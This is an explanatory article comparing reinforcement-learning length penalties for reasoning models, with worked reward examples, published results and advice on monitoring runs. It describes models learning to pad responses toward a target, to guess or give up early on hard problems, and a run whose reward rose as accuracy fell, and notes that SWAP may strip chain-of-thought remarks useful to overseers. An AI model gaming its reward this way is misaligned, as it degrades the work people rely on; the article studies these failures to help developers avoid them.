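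Lowering the length limit is attractive because it is simple. Every training run already has a limit, and there is no coefficient to tune. Rollouts also take less compute because generation stops at the limit. Hou and colleagues add a sentence to the prompt stating the limit.

*L* is hard to choose. If it is far below the model's usual length, nearly every rollout earns 0 and the model has little to learn from. Hou and colleagues warn that too strict a limit can seriously harm performance, so they also tried lowering it in stages.

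A token limit used in training does not hold once the model is in use. Hou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 2,000 tokens and then tested it with a limit of 32,768. It averaged 2,356 tokens on MATH-500 but 7,574 on AIME 2024, where it had averaged 15,484 before training. They take this as a sign that the model can still think at length about difficult questions. Training may also have failed to teach the model to solve hard problems briefly. If every rollout on a problem exceeds the limit, all of them earn 0 and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

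A cutoff may work well even though it is cruder than the other formulas. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, that accuracy falls because of poor optimisation, not because the penalty is too simple. They kept plain truncation, changed other parts of the training algorithm, and cut response length by over 70% with higher accuracy than any earlier method they compared. If they are right, a developer whose model loses accuracy should check the rest of the training setup before designing a more elaborate penalty.

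### L1: a target length in the prompt

The three designs so far produce a model with one habitual length for a given problem. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted the user to choose. They added an instruction to every training problem, such as "Think for 600 tokens", with a target drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and rewarded the model for coming close to it:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − length|

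Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003. With a target of 600 tokens, the correct rollouts in the example score 0.94, 1.00 and 0.85, and the wrong one scores −0.09. The 600-token rollout scores higher than the 400-token one, whereas Arora and Zanette's reward and Kimi's both rank the 400-token rollout higher.

Some training of this kind seems to be necessary for length instructions to work. Arora and Zanette found that the reasoning models they tested did not follow an instruction to answer in fewer than a given number of tokens. After L1's training, average lengths came within about 3% of the target on maths problems, but the error was 20% to 40% on subjects outside the training data.

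The obvious drawback is that the model gets more reward for padding a short solution up to the target. Given the same instruction, it also uses as many tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one. *E1* points out that a user who asks for an absolute number of tokens has to know beforehand how difficult the problem is, and proposes letting the user set a relative level of effort instead.

The penalty can also favour a wrong answer over a correct one when the target is far from the length the question requires. At α = 0.0003, missing the target by 3,333 tokens lowers the reward as much as getting the answer wrong. If the target is 100 tokens, a correct solution of 3,900 tokens gets a reward of −0.14, while a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens gets 0.

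Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the target as a ceiling:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (target − length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. With the same α and target, the correct rollouts earn 0.56, 0.50 and 0.35, and the wrong one earns 0. A shorter correct solution now always earns at least as much as a longer one, so padding never raises the reward. A correct solution slightly over the ceiling still earns something, and the reward falls gradually with length, which gives the algorithm differences to learn from that a sharp cutoff would not. L1-Max often did better than the exact version with as few as half the tokens.

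The rewards for the whole example are as follows, with the exact version of L1 in one column and L1-Max in another:

| Rollout | Arora and Zanette (α = 0.4) | Kimi k1.5 (β = 0.4) | ThinkPrune (budget 1,000) | L1 (target 600) | L1-Max (target 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Correct, 600 tokens | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 1,100 tokens | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
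| Wrong, 300 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |

### When every rollout is correct

Without the wrong rollout, the model in the example has solved the problem three times out of three, and the leave-one-out advantages under Arora and Zanette's reward become +0.14, +0.05 and −0.18. The negative advantage belongs to the 1,100-token solution, which had a positive one when there was a wrong answer to compare it with. Training now makes this correct solution less likely solely because of its length.

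This will usually be the case on problems the model has mastered. If it solves a problem 98% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight rollouts contain no mistake, and in those groups nothing opposes the pressure to get shorter. The opposing signal comes only from groups with a failed rollout, and it grows if short rollouts begin to fail more often.

A small α keeps the pressure mild only if the algorithm doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If it does, α cancels out, as the size of a flat deduction does, and the advantages in this example are +1.02, +0.34 and −1.36 for any α above zero. Arora and Zanette left the division out for this reason. When they put it back for comparison, with α at only 0.05, length fell so quickly that accuracy dropped sharply.

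Under ThinkPrune's budget, if all the rollouts for a problem are correct and within the limit, they all earn 1 and the model learns nothing from it. With the exact version of L1, rollouts that are all correct are still rewarded according to how close their length is to the target, which can make responses longer as well as shorter.

### Responses already under the budget

The 400-token and 600-token rollouts receive the same reward under ThinkPrune, so a budget does not directly encourage the model to shorten a response that already fits. Lewis-Lim and colleagues contrast this with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which pushes every response to be shorter. The difference matters for easy questions, where even a very padded response, such as QwQ-32B's 1,248 tokens on elementary-school maths, would fit within a 4,000-token budget.

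A length limit puts some indirect pressure on the model to shorten responses that are already under it. Lengths vary between attempts, so a model that averages 900 tokens will sometimes exceed a limit of 1,000 and can increase its reward by leaving a margin. Habits that the model unlearns on long problems may also disappear from short ones. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the original model used 453 tokens to understand a simple question about walking distances, and the trained model used 166.

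Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each kind of pressure separately and measured its reasoning on prediction and decision tasks unrelated to the training problems. ThinkPrune shortened the chain of thought by 42% and Kimi's reward shortened it by 65%. Other settings of *L* and β would have given different figures, so these results cannot be used to rank the two methods. The ThinkPrune result does show that a budget can shorten reasoning on tasks very different from the training problems.

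A budget suits a base model whose surplus is in a small number of very long responses, because it targets those responses and disturbs the rest less. It will probably leave much of the surplus in place if the check on the base model found it mostly in fairly short responses to problems that the model nearly always solves.

### Short wrong answers

Suppose a developer subtracts 0.4 points per 1,000 tokens from every rollout, correct or not. On a problem where the model fails four times, with 300, 400, 600 and 1,100 tokens, the rewards are −0.12, −0.16, −0.24 and −0.44. The 300-token failure has an advantage of +0.16 and the 1,100-token failure has −0.27. Training therefore makes the shortest failure more likely, and the model learns to give up early on problems where a longer attempt might have succeeded. Once it stops making long attempts, it no longer produces the successes that would reinforce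 them.

Arora and Zanette, ThinkPrune and L1-Max avoid this by giving every wrong rollout 0. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also applies its length term only to correct answers, but it gives −1 to a response that exceeds the maximum length, which is a lower reward than an ordinary wrong answer gets. A model nearing the limit is therefore better off guessing than running over, even when the guess is almost certainly wrong. Under ThinkPrune, a wrong guess and an unfinished response both earn 0, so the only reason to guess is the chance of being right.

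Kimi's reward still creates some pressure against long attempts at unsolved problems, though not among failures below the midpoint in length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues correctly note that it never rewards a wrong answer for being short, but the model learns from differences in reward within the group. If the same four failures make up a group, the first three earn 0 and the 1,100-token one earns −0.20. The leave-one-out calculation then gives each of the three shorter failures an advantage of +0.07 and the longest an advantage of −0.20.

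With the exact version of L1, a wrong answer earns more reward the closer its length is to the target. If the target is short, the model learns to answer quickly even when it can't solve the problem within that length. That may be acceptable, since the user asked for a short response, but the answer will often be a guess.

### What the optimality proof establishes

Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealised setting, their penalty does not reduce accuracy. The model that maximises their reward answers every training problem correctly, using the shortest correct response available.

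The proof assumes that each problem has a finite list of possible responses and that the model's parameters can be set to produce any probability distribution over that list. It also assumes coverage, meaning that every list contains at least one correct response. The length function *f* (the sigmoid in the actual reward) must increase with length and stay between 0 and 1, and α must be below 1.

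The argument then takes two steps:

1. Every correct response earns at least 1 − α, which is more than 0, and every wrong one earns 0. If the best model gave any probability to a wrong response, moving that probability to a correct one would raise its expected reward. But no model can beat the best one, so it never answers wrongly.
2. Among correct responses, a shorter one earns more as long as α is above 0. If the best model gave any probability to a response longer than the shortest correct one, moving that probability to the shortest would again raise the reward. So the best model writes only the shortest correct responses.

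(In their own version of the second step, Arora and Zanette compare the model's average length with any shorter correct response. That comparison needs more than an increasing *f*, because the average of a curved function can differ from its value at the average. Comparing with the shortest correct response avoids the problem, and the conclusion stands.)

Real training meets neither assumption. A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training cannot change the probabilities for one problem without affecting others. Shortening its answers to easy questions may also shorten its attempts at hard ones. Coverage fails too, because the model learns only from the rollouts it samples, and a short correct solution that turns up once in a million attempts is very unlikely to appear in a sample of eight.

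The proof also doesn't require the idealised model's responses to contain any reasoning, so the shortest correct response to "What is 1 + 1?" is just "2", and the shortest correct response to a competition problem is just its answer. A model that could assign any probabilities to responses could give only the answer to every question, leaving no chain of thought to read. Real models can't do this, so they need written reasoning.

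The proof also differs from the algorithm in treating *f* as fixed. In training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current rollouts and change as the model does. Arora and Zanette acknowledge that this makes their *f* "not a true function".

When short solutions are less reliable than long ones, α determines how much accuracy the model can trade for brevity. At α = 0.4, a correct rollout of average length earns a reward of 0.80, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89. If the average-length attempts always succeed and the shorter ones succeed 90% of the time, both have an expected reward of about 0.80. The model can therefore give up about ten percentage points of accuracy for that much brevity without losing reward. At α = 0.05, it can give up only about one point. Arora and Zanette's models lost some accuracy at most settings, usually more as α increased.

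*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* analyses a small penalty per token more realistically, because it considers restricted classes of models instead of assuming that every distribution is possible. Under its criterion, Blackwell optimality, a model must remain the best in its class for every sufficiently small penalty. Such a model is as accurate as any in the class, and length only decides between equally accurate models. The practical lesson is to keep the penalty small, although the criterion alone doesn't specify how small.

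The proof also does not carry over unchanged to the other designs. Under the same assumptions, if every problem has a correct response within the budget, any mixture of such responses maximises ThinkPrune's reward, so the reward does not favour the shortest. With the exact version of L1, the ideal model would produce correct responses of exactly the target length, including any padding needed to reach it.

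### Fitting the design to the purpose

For a general reduction in compute, Arora and Zanette's reward is a reasonable starting point, with a low α and without dividing the advantages by their standard deviation. The experiments take fairly little compute. Arora and Zanette used 3,200 maths problems and 100 training steps, and a run for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 20 hours on eight processors. However, each value of α needs its own run and produces a separate model, so the total compute grows with the number of values tried.

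A budget makes more sense when very long responses use most of the compute, or when the team wants to change its training code as little as possible. Hou and colleagues tested every saved version of each model on problems kept out of training, discarded those that had lost more than a tenth of the original accuracy, and chose the remaining version with the shortest responses. The same rule could be used with other designs, and a team that cares more about accuracy can set a stricter limit than a tenth.

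L1-Max lets one model serve users who need different amounts of reasoning. It takes longer to train, with 700 steps on the exact reward and 120 more on the ceiling, and someone still has to choose a target for each request. Aggarwal and Welleck also limited responses to about 4,000 tokens during training because of their computing budget, so their results are weak evidence about control over much longer reasoning.

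## Adjusting the penalty to the problem, the stage of training and the step

In most of the basic designs, the developer chooses a coefficient or a budget before training and keeps it fixed. But training problems vary widely in difficulty, the model gets better at them during the run, and some passages of a response contribute more than others to reaching the answer. Several newer rewards adjust the penalty to these differences. These rewards also add settings to choose, so the gain has to justify the extra work.

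### Why one setting fits some problems badly

Suppose a developer gives each correct rollout 1 point and deducts 0.05 points per 1,000 tokens. On an easy problem, the model finds correct solutions of 500 and 1,500 tokens, which score 0.975 and 0.925. On a hard problem, it finds correct solutions of 6,000 and 16,000 tokens, which score 0.70 and 0.20. The longer solution is roughly three times the length of the shorter one in both cases, but the difference in reward is 0.05 on the easy problem and 0.50 on the hard one. The incentive to shorten is therefore ten times as strong on the problem where the model is more likely to need the extra text.

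The penalty also weakens what the model learns from a rare correct solution. If those two solutions are the only correct ones among eight rollouts, the leave-one-out advantage of the 16,000-token solution falls from 0.86 without the penalty to 0.10 with it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) calls this a "difficulty-penalty mismatch" and cites it as one reason that simply adding a length penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance.

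A fixed budget has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a budget of 4,000 tokens per attempt and 16 attempts per problem. At the start, nearly half of the problems had no rewarded attempt, mainly because all 16 exceeded the budget. Later in training, all 16 attempts earned the reward on about 40% of problems. The model learned nothing from either group of problems, because the budget was too tight for the first and too loose for the second.

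Arora and Zanette's reward partly solves this by comparing each solution with other correct solutions to the same problem. But its coefficient is the same whether the model solves a problem once in eight attempts or every time.

### Difficulty

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) makes the charge depend on how often the model succeeds. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use this reward, where *K* is the number of rollouts per problem and the solve rate is the share of them that are correct:

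reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × max(solve rate, 1/*K*)

With β = 0.0001 and 16 rollouts, 1,000 extra tokens cost 0.094 points on a problem that the model solves 15 times, 0.013 on one that it solves twice and 0.006 on one that it never solves. (The paper's abstract describes the penalty as inversely related to the solve rate, but the formula makes it proportional.)

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small maths model already trained with reinforcement learning. Its token use fell by about half on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME with little loss of accuracy, in tests that capped responses at 4,096 tokens or fewer. The trained model wrote 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original. The ratio was 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's fixed coefficient, so most of this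 effect may not require adjusting the penalty to the solve rate.

The choice of β raises a further doubt. In the main experiment it was 0.0000001, so a 10,000-token response lost at most a thousandth of a point. This penalty is negligible when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are right, the usual division by the standard deviation cancels β, as it does α, so a flat penalty of the same size would have almost the same effect. The division also removes the protection for unsolved problems, because even a tiny penalty then favours shorter wrong answers. Leaving the division out, as Arora and Zanette did, would let the solve rate adjust the penalty as intended, but β would then have to be much larger.

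ExpThink adjusts to difficulty through the model's own past solutions. Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, keep a record of the shortest correct solution to each training problem and update it after every batch:

new record = min(old record, shortest correct rollout in this batch)

A correct rollout earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record and 0.5 if it is longer. A wrong one earns 0. If the record is 2,000 tokens, correct solutions of up to 2,200 tokens earn the full reward. Once the model finds a correct solution of 1,500 tokens, the threshold drops to 1,650. Problems that the model has never solved start with a record equal to the maximum response length, so the first correct solutions earn the full reward whatever their length.

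Bian and colleagues also divide each advantage by the number of correct rollouts in the group instead of the standard deviation. If only 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, one short and one long, their advantages are +0.45 and +0.20, so training reinforces both. If all 16 are correct and half are short, the short ones get +0.016 and the long ones −0.016, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would give +1 and −1. Training therefore still discourages long solutions to easy problems, but much more gently.

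For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the average response length on MATH-500 fell from 5,315 tokens to 756, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.2%. On AIME 2024, length fell from 11,904 tokens to 4,581 and accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.6%.

The record can only fall, so a lucky guess sets a permanent target that the model may have no reliable way to meet. *SmartThinker* describes the same risk with the shortest correct rollout. In a preliminary run, the average record dropped from about 5,500 tokens to 1,000 within 55 training steps, while the average response was still about 6,300. Most correct solutions were then probably over the threshold, so the reward for long correct solutions is very important. When Bian and colleagues reduced it from 0.5 to 0 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 7.9%, compared with 27.9% before training. Raising it to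 0.7 gave 35.8%, with responses about 40% longer than at 0.5.

A simpler option is to give easy problems a smaller budget. Liu and colleagues trained their finished 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 150 steps, with a limit of 2,000 tokens on problems it usually solved and 4,000 on the rest. Average length fell by a further 15%, to 2,106 tokens, at about the same accuracy. The extra steps or the lower limit alone might have produced some of that reduction.

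### Strength over time

A coefficient that is right at the start of training may be too strong or too weak later on. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, let the developer specify an average length instead, and adjust the coefficient, λ, to reach it. This is a standard technique for constrained optimisation, in which λ acts as the price of breaking the constraint. A correct rollout starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −1, and each then loses

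λ × max(0, length / target − 1)

with the result kept between −1 and 1. After each training step, λ changes according to the average length of the batch:

new λ = λ + 0.005 × (average length / target − 1)

Li and colleagues keep λ between 0 and 1. For their smaller model, they used a target of 4,000 tokens and a starting λ of 0.1. If the first batch averages 12,000 tokens, three times the target, λ rises by 0.005 × 2, from 0.100 to 0.110. The reward for a correct solution of 12,000 tokens then falls from 0.80 to 0.78. If λ later reaches 0.300 and a batch averages 3,000 tokens, 25% below the target, λ falls by 0.005 × 0.25, to about 0.299.

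The two updates differ in size because an average can be several times the target but never more than 100% below it. λ can therefore fall by at most 0.005 per step, so the penalty eases slowly if training overshoots. The formula stops penalising any response that is within the target, whereas Arora and Zanette's reward has no such cutoff. A wrong answer already gets the minimum reward of −1, so the penalty does not favour short wrong answers over long ones.

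Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Across four maths competitions, its average length fell from 15,727 tokens to 5,873, while accuracy went from 33.1% to 33.9%. For their larger model, with 4 billion parameters and a target of 8,000 tokens, length fell by 38% but accuracy also fell, from 75.5% to 70.1%. A controller can hold the average length near a target, but it can't detect whether that target is too low.

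*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts its penalty coefficient to the model's accuracy, so the penalty weakens when shortening the reasoning lowers accuracy too much. It reports over 50% fewer tokens at comparable accuracy, and a better trade-off than a fixed version of the same penalty, which risked collapse. Accuracy seems a safer signal to follow than token count, since developers usually know better how much accuracy is acceptable than how many tokens the problems need.

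### Timing

A penalty can do most damage early in training, when the model is still learning how to solve the problems. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, applied Kimi's length reward from the first step of a run on logic puzzles. Responses quickly collapsed to very short ones and accuracy became unstable. Their "lazy" length penalty avoids this by acting only under three conditions:

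1. The rollout is correct.
2. Accuracy on the current batch is close to the best so far, within 5 percentage points in the logic experiment.
3. The rollout is more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct one, 200 in that experiment.

A correct rollout that meets the second condition but not the third gets a constant bonus of 0.5. If it meets all three, the length term is

0.5 − (length − shortest correct) / (longest correct − shortest correct)

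Suppose the correct rollouts have 400, 600 and 1,100 tokens. With an allowance of 200, the first two get 0.5, so shortening the 600-token solution would earn no extra reward. The longest gets −0.5. If the best batch accuracy so far is 70% and the current batch is at 62%, the length term is zero for every rollout, and training focuses on correctness until accuracy recovers.

The logic experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model without special training in long reasoning, and tested it on puzzles involving two to eight people. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought accuracy to 79%, and the lazy penalty brought it to 93%. The finished model wrote 535 tokens per response instead of 2,632.

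The penalty also saved tokens in training because it shortened rollouts during the main run. Averaged over all training steps, response length was 889 tokens instead of 1,477, a fall of 40%. In three maths training set-ups, the saving was between 11% and 33%, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. A penalty introduced after the main run can't save the tokens that run has already used. In large runs, where producing rollouts takes much of the compute, the saving in training could matter as much as the saving for users.

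Removing conditions showed that applying the penalty only to correct rollouts prevented the worst of the collapse. Without a length allowance, responses were shortest but accuracy fell, while allowances from 100 to 300 tokens all worked about equally well. Applying the penalty regardless of batch accuracy also shortened responses further but lowered accuracy somewhat.

Other methods apply the accuracy condition to each problem separately. In *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), the penalty starts only when the share of correct rollouts for a problem passes a threshold. Moonshot AI used a similar condition in Toggle, its method for training Kimi K2.5, a much larger model than any in these experiments. According to Raschka, Toggle alternates between two phases. In one, correct solutions must stay within a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct rollouts, but only if the model solves the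 problem often enough. In the other, the usual maximum length applies, so the model continues to learn from long solutions. Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and reported 25% to 30% fewer tokens with little change in benchmark scores. The small models saved more, but this result is better evidence of what a frontier developer could expect.

### Which part of the text to penalise

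Every reward so far scores the response as a whole, so the tokens of a decisive step and those of a redundant check get the same advantage. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, try to separate them. Their method, SWAP, works in four stages:

1. It divides the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens, with at most 25 steps.
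2. After each step, it measures the log-probability that the model gives to the known correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. The change from the previous step is the gain.
3. If the response is longer than the median correct rollout for that problem, it computes a total penalty of λ × (length − median) / median.
4. It divides this penalty among the steps in proportion to e^(−gain/τ), so the least useful steps bear most of it. The temperature τ controls how uneven the division is.

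A step's reward is its progress minus its share of the penalty. Progress counts only a rise above the highest log-probability so far, so the model gets no credit for lowering the log-probability and then raising it back.

Take a correct response of four steps and 1,400 tokens on a problem where the median is 1,000. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 0.4. If the log-probability of the answer is −3.0 before any reasoning and τ is 1, the steps might score as follows:

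| Step | Log-probability afterwards | Gain | Progress | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1.47 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

SWAP normalises these rewards and adds them to the ordinary advantage for correctness, but only in correct rollouts. Each token gets credit for its own step and all later ones, so an early step that leads to a breakthrough is also rewarded.

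This training reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average length on five maths tests from 9,775 tokens to 3,486 and raised its accuracy from 47.7% to 53.4%. The penalty explains little of the gain in accuracy, because a version trained with the progress reward but no length penalty reached 52.5%, with 5,726 tokens.

Under SWAP, a step is useful only if it brings the response closer to the known answer, so a check that finds no mistake scores zero. A remark that would help an overseer also receives a large share of the penalty if it doesn't help reach the answer. SWAP could therefore remove such remarks more selectively than a penalty on the whole response would, though the experiments did not test this.

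### Training low, medium and high effort

All these methods train a model to reason more briefly by default. Effort settings require a single model that can reason at several lengths and follow an instruction that selects one. Raschka describes two ways to train such a model, which developers can combine. They can fine-tune it on examples that pair each effort label with responses of suitable length, or they can put the label in the prompt during reinforcement learning and change the length penalty to match.

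Thinking Machines used the second method for its open model Inkling. The prompt includes an effort level between 0 and 1, and the penalty per token is larger at low effort than at high effort. The company has not published the exact formula, but suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model solves a problem 60% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 85% of the time with 8,000. With a penalty of 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the short attempt has an expected reward of 0.40 and the long one 0.05. With a penalty of 0.01 points, the rewards are 0.58 and 0.77. Training therefore favours the short attempt at low effort and the long attempt at high effort.

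DeepSeek and Moonshot first trained separate specialist models, then trained a single model to imitate them all. For DeepSeek V4, each reasoning mode had its own specialist, with its own length penalty and maximum length. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine specialists, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task. It began with a generous token budget for maximum effort and lowered it for the other levels. On simple problems with checkable answers, a response over the budget earned −1 and a wrong answer within it earned 0, which encourages guessing when the budget is tight.

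NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's medium-effort setting on examples that another model had generated at medium effort. About 2.5% of the prompts in its subsequent reinforcement learning used that setting, with rewards adjusted for length. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) developed ThinkDial, an open recipe whose medium mode uses half the tokens of its high mode with a performance loss of under 10%.

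Users can get the long reasoning back with effort settings, but not after compression. Toggle has two training phases, but users cannot switch between them, so its saving applies to every response. A developer can combine effort settings with compression by penalising length even at the highest setting, so a model with a full range of settings may still be unable to reason at the length it once did. DeepSeek penalised length in its maximum mode, though less than in its ordinary reasoning mode.

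### Comparisons with a simple penalty

An adaptive method may look good because of its base model, its training data or the rest of the training algorithm. A fair test changes only the penalty and tries the simple version at several strengths. Three of the five methods have comparisons that come close:

| Experiment | Adaptive version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| LEASH, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.9% with 5,873 tokens | Constant λ: 31.5% with 6,635 |
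| LEASH, 4 billion parameters, target 8,000 | 70.1% with 12,042 tokens | Constant λ: 69.9% with 12,072 |
| Lazy penalty, logic puzzles | 93% with 535 tokens | Arora and Zanette: 68% with 843; Kimi's reward after the main run: 82% with 763 |
| Lazy penalty, DeepScaleR maths set-up | 48.0% with 1,700 tokens | Arora and Zanette: 35.5% with 1,537; Kimi's reward after the main run: 46.8% with 1,678 |
| SWAP, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.4% with 3,486 tokens | Same penalty spread evenly over the steps: 53.4% with 4,676 |

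The lazy penalty has the best evidence. Yuan and colleagues tested the alternatives in the same training set-ups, including four strengths of Arora and Zanette's reward. That reward's 35.5% in the maths set-up is suspiciously low, since ordinary training without a penalty scored 47.2%. One possible cause is division by the standard deviation, which Arora and Zanette had deliberately left out. Kimi's reward, added after the main run, is a stronger rival. Across the three maths set-ups, the finished models were about as accurate as those trained with the lazy penalty, and their responses were about as short. The reason to prefer the lazy penalty in maths is therefore that it saves tokens during training. On the logic puzzles, it also produced a better model.

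SWAP's comparison isolates the effect of dividing the penalty unevenly, which saved 25% of the tokens at the same accuracy. But the comparison used only one penalty strength, and a stronger even penalty might have closed some of the gap. LEASH's constant version used only the starting value of λ, so the comparison doesn't show that the controller beats the best fixed value. The controller made almost no difference for the larger model at the tighter target.

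The comparison is missing for ALP and ExpThink. Xiang and colleagues explain that they lacked the resources to train the alternatives and used public models, which differ in training data, settings and number of steps. Bian and colleagues tested variations of their own method but left an equal-compute comparison with the underlying training algorithm to future work.

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence against elaborate penalties. They tested four penalties with the same improved training algorithm: a plain token limit, a gradual cosine penalty, L1-Max and LASER, the target-based reward from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025). The penalties balanced accuracy and length differently, but none gave a better overall trade-off than the plain limit. They did not test any of the five adaptive methods. Their algorithm also discards problems where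 all rollouts or none earn the reward, so it already adjusts crudely to difficulty, and an adaptive penalty may have less to add.

A short limit doesn't always work so well. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewarded brevity only on easy problems and shortened DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses significantly with almost no loss of performance. Lowering the training limit alone barely shortened the responses. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026), however, warns that training with a short limit may itself shorten responses, so researchers may be crediting the length reward with savings it did not cause.

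A developer can determine whether the adaptive penalty is worth keeping for a particular model by doing three sets of runs from the same starting point, with the same data, number of steps and maximum length. One set has no length reward, one has a simple penalty and one has the adaptive penalty, with each penalty tried at several strengths. The adaptive penalty is worth keeping if it gives shorter responses than the simple one at the same accuracy. The runs without a length reward show how much responses would have shortened anyway.

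## Running the training and recognising failure

A run with a length penalty can fail while its average reward rises, because the model is rewarded for using fewer tokens as well as for answering correctly. The developer therefore has to track accuracy and length separately, and go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) if accuracy falls.

### What to record

Accuracy on problems kept out of training matters most, and it should be broken down by difficulty. *CRISP* (2026) shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's responses by training it on its own outputs. Accuracy held until responses to MATH-500 were about half their original length, then fell on AIME 2024 before it fell on the easier MATH-500, so a developer watching only MATH-500 would have noticed too late. The method was not a length penalty, but accuracy probably falls first on harder problems under a penalty too.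 The difficulty groups should be based on the base model's solve rates and stay fixed during the run. If the developer regroups the problems at each checkpoint, problems the model can no longer solve move into the hard group, and accuracy in the easy group still looks fine.

The program that grades the answers can also make a change in format look like a change in ability. *CRISP* describes a case where a strict grader undercounted the base model's correct answers because the model boxed its result without the "Answer:" line that the prompt asked for.

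The developer should log the length of the reasoning and the length of the answer separately, along with the share of responses cut off at the token limit. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens, eight responses finish at 4,000 and two would need 14,000. Without the limit, the average would be 6,000 tokens, but the logged average is 4,800, or 4,000 if the log includes only finished responses. Lowering the limit would reduce the logged average further, even if the model had learned nothing.

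It is also worth tracking entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A sharp drop means the rollouts are becoming alike. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), AI agents designed ten variants of a training algorithm to shorten responses. Entropy and reward stayed fairly stable in the successful runs. This is only an association, but logging entropy takes little compute.

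### Muse Spark: longer, shorter, longer again

Length can rise at times during a successful run. Meta describes three phases in the training of Muse Spark. At first the model improved by thinking longer. Then the length penalty caused thought compression, where the model solved problems with significantly fewer tokens. After that it extended its solutions again and performed better still.

Meta calls this a "phase transition" and says it occurred on "a subset of evaluations such as AIME". The announcement does not name the other evaluations in the subset or describe what happened on the rest. Its text gives no token counts, accuracy figures or penalty strength for any phase, so it doesn't establish how much compute the compression saved or whether the final responses were shorter than those before compression.

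Meta attributes the compression to the penalty but does not explain why the compression happened when it did or why length rose again. There are several hypotheses.

One possible reason for response length to rise, fall and rise again during training is that the value of extra tokens changes. If the reward is accuracy minus λ times length, longer reasoning raises the reward as long as each extra token adds more than λ to accuracy. Suppose the penalty for 1,000 tokens equals one percentage point of accuracy. Early in training, another 1,000 tokens might raise accuracy by three points, so longer responses earn more. Later they might add only half a point, so shorter responses earn more. Once the model has learned to write more densely, 1,000 tokens contain more useful reasoning and might again add more than a point.

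Compression might also have begun when the model learned to solve many of its training problems, because nothing counteracts the pressure to shorten when every rollout in a group is correct. This could explain why compression started suddenly, but not why the reasoning later lengthened, unless the training began to include harder problems.

Alternatively, Meta may have changed the penalty during the run, as it does not say whether the penalty stayed constant. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) proposes a schedule that rewards length until accuracy stabilises and then penalises it, which would produce the first two phases by design.

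A developer who sees the same pattern can test these explanations by plotting the coefficient and the share of all-correct groups alongside length. If length starts rising again, that is no reason to stop the run as long as held-out accuracy rises too. If accuracy stays flat, the model is probably padding.

### A rising reward and a worse model

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Latent Thinking*, report a run that failed within 50 steps. They started with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions to school maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The last column estimates the average reward by applying the reward formula to these test results, not from the training log.

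| Training step | Accuracy | Average length | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 tokens | 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 tokens | 0.416 − 0.241 = 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 tokens | 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 |

The optimiser worked correctly, and the fault was in the reward. At 0.005 points per token, 200 tokens reduced the reward as much as a wrong answer. Saving 49 tokens was therefore enough to offset a loss of 24.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the model lost only 18.3.

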